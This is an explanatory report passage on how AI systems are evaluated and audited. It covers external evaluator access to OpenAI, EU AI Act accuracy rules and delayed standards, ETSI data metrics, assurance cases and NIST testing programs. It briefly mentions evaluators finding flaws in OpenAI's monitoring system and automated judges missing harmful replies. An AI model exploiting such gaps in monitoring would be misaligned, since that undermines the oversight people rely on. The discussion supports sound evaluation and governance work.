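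Developers also fear that evaluators could take confidential information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI last summer, both researchers had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

These reasons justify withholding some information, but they don't explain everything companies withhold. Disclosing carbon emissions would not help anyone build a weapon, yet the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed little or nothing about their environmental impact. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure.

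When material really is sensitive, evaluators can examine it in private and publish their conclusions. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, companies could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI's arrangements have moved partway toward this. After the summer visit, OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

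In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. But OpenAI may not redact Apollo's findings just because they are unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

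## Standards, assurance cases and official measurement programs

The evaluators' agreements with OpenAI are voluntary. A law can force a developer to meet a requirement, but officials then need a way to check whether the developer has.

### A legal duty without a measure

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The systems it classes as high-risk include programs that assess whether people can repay a loan, programs that screen job applicants, and safety components of medical devices and lifts. The main technical requirement, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is that high-risk systems achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Where appropriate, developers must also take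 measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds. It instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so legislators created the duty before there was an accepted way to measure whether a system meets it. The instruction names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. That omission matters because Article 15 classes adversarial examples under cybersecurity, while researchers who measure robust accuracy class them under robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the legal terms with machine learning research to help people who write standards and benchmarks.

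Without an agreed metric, a declared accuracy can mislead buyers. Suppose 5 percent of a bank's loan applicants would fail to repay. A program that approves everyone is useless for screening, but its developer could truthfully declare 95 percent accuracy. A better program that catches 60 percent of the applicants who would fail to repay and wrongly rejects 4 percent of the others would be 94.2 percent accurate (0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 60).

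### Unfinished European standards

The EU expects technical standards to supply the missing detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognized, authorities presume its system meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

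The first harmonised standard arrived in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it covers quality management, the subject of Article 17. A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Good procedures make careless mistakes less likely, but they don't specify how accurate a credit model has to be.

The standards closest to Article 15 are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list current as of July, includes drafts on cybersecurity and on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. An older Portail Qualité list included a general draft called "Accuracy and robustness", but the July list of major standards does not, and the draft's old number is now used for a draft on transparency. The committee may have moved the work elsewhere. International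 bodies have already published a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but following an international standard does not create a presumption of conformity unless the EU recognizes that standard.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they can skip the final vote on a draft if national members respond well to it, and leave any comments for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. The first version of a standard could therefore be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The Commission must still check each finished standard against the Act before recognizing it (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Outsiders may find the process hard to follow, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on November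 27 to make it more open.

By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as large language models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but the European Parliament notes that following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

Because the standards were late, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If the accuracy standard is late again, a lender's supplier will have to make its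 own case to the authorities that its system's accuracy is appropriate. A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterward, so some older credit models may not have to meet the accuracy requirement for years.

### Auditing a developer

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

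An auditor examines what a developer does, such as whether it ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, while an evaluator examines what the model does. Suppose a developer's policy is to withhold any model that complies with more than 1 percent of test requests for help with weapons. The developer measures a rate of 0.5 percent using an automated judge and releases the model. An auditor could correctly confirm that the developer followed its policy. But if the judge misses three quarters of the harmful replies, the true rate is 2 percent, and someone would have to reread the replies to find out.

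An audit of an AI company can reveal things that no test of its models would, such as a safety team's warning that managers ignored. Audits would be more useful if auditors had a shared set of measurements to check companies against, as financial auditors have accounting rules. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, covers their access and independence but doesn't specify how good a model's results must be.

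### Eighteen metrics for data

Some technical standards work does define quantities precisely. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European standards organization ETSI, defines 18 metrics, with formulas, for the data that developers use to train and test models. Completeness, for example, is the share of required values that are present. If five records from a pump should each contain five values and three of the 25 values are missing, the completeness is 22/25, or 88 percent. ETSI recommends turning the report's definitions into a formal specification.

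ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets. One contains simulated sensor readings from 100 aircraft engines. The other has 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to train models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows some of the results.

| Data | Metric | What ETSI calculated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Accuracy | share of 192 temperature readings within three standard deviations of their own average | 100% |
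| Engines | Timeliness | share of 1,000 simulated messages that arrived within 100 milliseconds | 99.4% |
| Engines | Traceability | share of four required items that the documentation clearly explains | 75% |
| Census | Completeness | share of values present | 99.1% |
| Census | Label quality | share of 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 whose label says they earn more than $50,000 | 100% |
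| Census | Coverage | share of five racial categories that appear in the data | 100% |
| Census | Representation bias | share of women with high incomes divided by the share of men | 0.36 |

The accuracy score is the least convincing. ETSI defines accuracy as agreement with the true values, but it had no true temperatures, so it compared the readings with their own average. A sensor that read one degree too high every time would also have scored 100 percent. ETSI gives the expected range of 640 to 645 degrees in Celsius in one place and in Rankine, an American engineering scale, in another. If the unit is Rankine, the range is only about 82 to 85 degrees Celsius. The choice of unit does not affect the accuracy score. The dataset lost a quarter of its traceability score for the same kind of problem, because its documentation leaves the units of some sensors unclear.

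The timeliness score describes a hypothetical network rather than the engine data. The dataset is a fixed file, so ETSI invented a network with an average delay of 50 milliseconds and measured how often its messages would be late.

For the census data, ETSI notes that a ratio below 0.8 often counts as evidence of bias. The ratio of 0.36 is a useful warning to anyone who trains a model on these records, but it can't show whether the data misrepresent women or correctly record that fewer of them had high incomes in 1994. Women make up only 33 percent of the records, which neither the coverage score nor the ratio reflects. Both would probably stay about the same if someone deleted half of the women's records at random. The perfect label score is based on less than half a percent of the records.

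ETSI acknowledges many of these limits. It concludes that the right metrics depend on how people will use the data, and that many scores require information from outside the dataset. It also considers true accuracy often impossible to calculate for demographic data. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* reports that the group behind the metrics also built a free tool to score any dataset. Shared formulas would at least let two companies calculate completeness in the same way. But a buyer who sees an accuracy score of 100% should ask what the seller compared the data with.

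### Arguing from evidence to a claim

A carmaker might have test statistics, attack results, weather records and an experiment with drivers, but no formula for averaging them. The main proposal for combining these different kinds of evidence is an assurance case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. They start with a top-level claim and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

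Suppose the carmaker wants to sell its sign-reading camera to the haulage company with the mountain route. The two companies agree that the camera is acceptable if drivers follow a wrong reading at no more than 1 sign in 100. The carmaker has retrained the classifier on photographs taken in sleet. It divides the top claim into five parts.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The camera misreads at most 4% of signs in clear weather | 30 errors on 1,000 photographs |
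| It misreads at most 10% of signs in sleet | 80 errors on 1,000 photographs taken in sleet |
| Drivers meet at most 10% of signs in sleet | ten years of weather records |
| Vandals have altered at most 0.1% of signs | road inspections |
| Drivers follow at most 20% of wrong readings | an experiment with the company's drivers |

If the first three claims are true, the camera misreads at most 4.6 percent of unaltered signs (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10). Assuming the worst about the altered signs raises the total to 4.7 percent. Drivers follow at most a fifth of these wrong readings, or 0.94 percent of all signs, so the top claim holds.

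Unlike a combined score, this argument needs no weights for accuracy and robustness. It also shows which evidence is irrelevant. A certificate for color changes of less than one brightness step would support none of the five claims, so the carmaker could not use it to make the case look stronger. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can identify the specific claim she disputes.

A long argument can look solid at every step and still leave a lot of doubt about its conclusion, though, because doubts about the parts add up. Suppose the reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of five claims. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If she knows nothing about how they are related, the probability could be from 75 to 95 percent. With 20 such claims, it would be about 36 percent if they were independent and could be as low as zero if they were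 not. The top claim may still be true when one of the parts is false, because another part may have turned out better than necessary.

Separate evidence for the same claim can reduce doubt. If two independent tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a flaw, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. Two tests that use photographs from the same camera may miss the same flaws, so the second may add almost nothing.

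Some of the claims may also depend on each other. The fewer mistakes the camera makes, the less drivers may check it. If they follow 60 percent of wrong readings instead of 20 percent, the final figure rises to 2.8 percent and the case fails. The case also contains no claim about fog, and the reviewer's 95 percent figures don't account for the possibility that everyone overlooked something.

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole assurance case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017) and showed that the methods can give implausible results. They recommended further validation before anyone uses the resulting confidence figures to approve a critical system. An assurance case can organize evidence well, but it does not yet produce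 an accepted measurement of trustworthiness.

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that supports that conclusion and stop when they have enough. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry he led, found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify serious dangers. The people involved had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

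The carmaker could make the same mistake without lying. If its first experiment finds that drivers follow 30 percent of wrong readings, the final figure is 1.4 percent and the case fails. The carmaker might decide that the instructions were confusing, change them and repeat the experiment until the result is 20 percent. To prevent this, the haulage company could insist that the carmaker fix the tests and limits in advance and share every result, including the failures. It could also pay a separate team to argue against accepting the camera. Researchers could test these safeguards by planting flaws in sample cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

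### NIST's measurement program

An assurance case depends on the quality of its evidence, and NIST is working on methods to improve that evidence. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists 21 open questions about measuring AI systems. They write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid.

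The first group of questions is about validity, including how well pre-release tests predict a system's later performance and risks, and when evaluators should let one AI system judge another. The second is about interpreting results, such as how to combine different evaluations and how to report uncertainty. The third is about measurement in real settings, such as how to find out whether a safeguard reduces harm. Together, the three groups cover most of the gaps in measuring and estimating trustworthiness. None of the 21 questions is directly about how to measure people's trust or make it match the evidence, although Keller and colleagues present the list only as an initial selection.

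The most immediately practical document is AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced in January 2026. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose of the test, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. Most benchmarks lack a shared written procedure, like the one for the laboratory blood glucose test, that lets another laboratory repeat the test. The guide could supply one. It is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST accepts can't serve every purpose. The companion AI 800-3 covers the statistics of benchmark accuracy, and AI 800-4 describes problems in monitoring models after release.

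A good procedure doesn't help if a model was trained on the test questions. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that developers can't see. Developers submit their models, and other organizations can submit private data and a task. The published results will include uncertainty. If NIST accepted the haulage company's photographs of signs in sleet, for instance, the company could find out how several models perform in its own conditions without giving the photographs to any developer.

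AITE is still very small. It started with three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos, and had results from one model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks and datasets, but will accept very few additions in the first phase. It warns in its *FAQs* that people should not expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. AITE addresses contamination and the need for a neutral tester, but does not yet do much to help predict how a model will perform elsewhere. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

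NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for organizations that want to test a system in their own work. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organization uses the four-stage method to design a series of "events" that produce data about the concepts it cares about, much as a decathlon tests an athlete in several ways. A bank might hold one event in which staff try to trick its chatbot, and another in which customers ask it about overdraft fees and then explain the answers in their own words. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, expects the method to be useful to managers who rely on checklists.

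TEVV-Athlon addresses the gap between a general test and a particular use. Results from customized tests are hard to compare, but two banks could share a few events, design the rest themselves, and compare at least their results on the shared events.

NIST has also outlined an international standard for testing AI. NIST does not expect the draft to recommend specific methods, because they are changing too quickly. This is reasonable, since a standard written too early could make a bad method compulsory in practice. But a supplier that has to declare the accuracy of a lender's AI system under the EU's rules will still need someone to choose the metric.

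Countries could also adopt incompatible methods, forcing developers to repeat their tests in each market. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this. The network brings together government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In February 2026 it published practices for automated evaluations that its members had preliminarily agreed on, along with open questions. Common practices would make results from different countries easier to compare without making those results valid.
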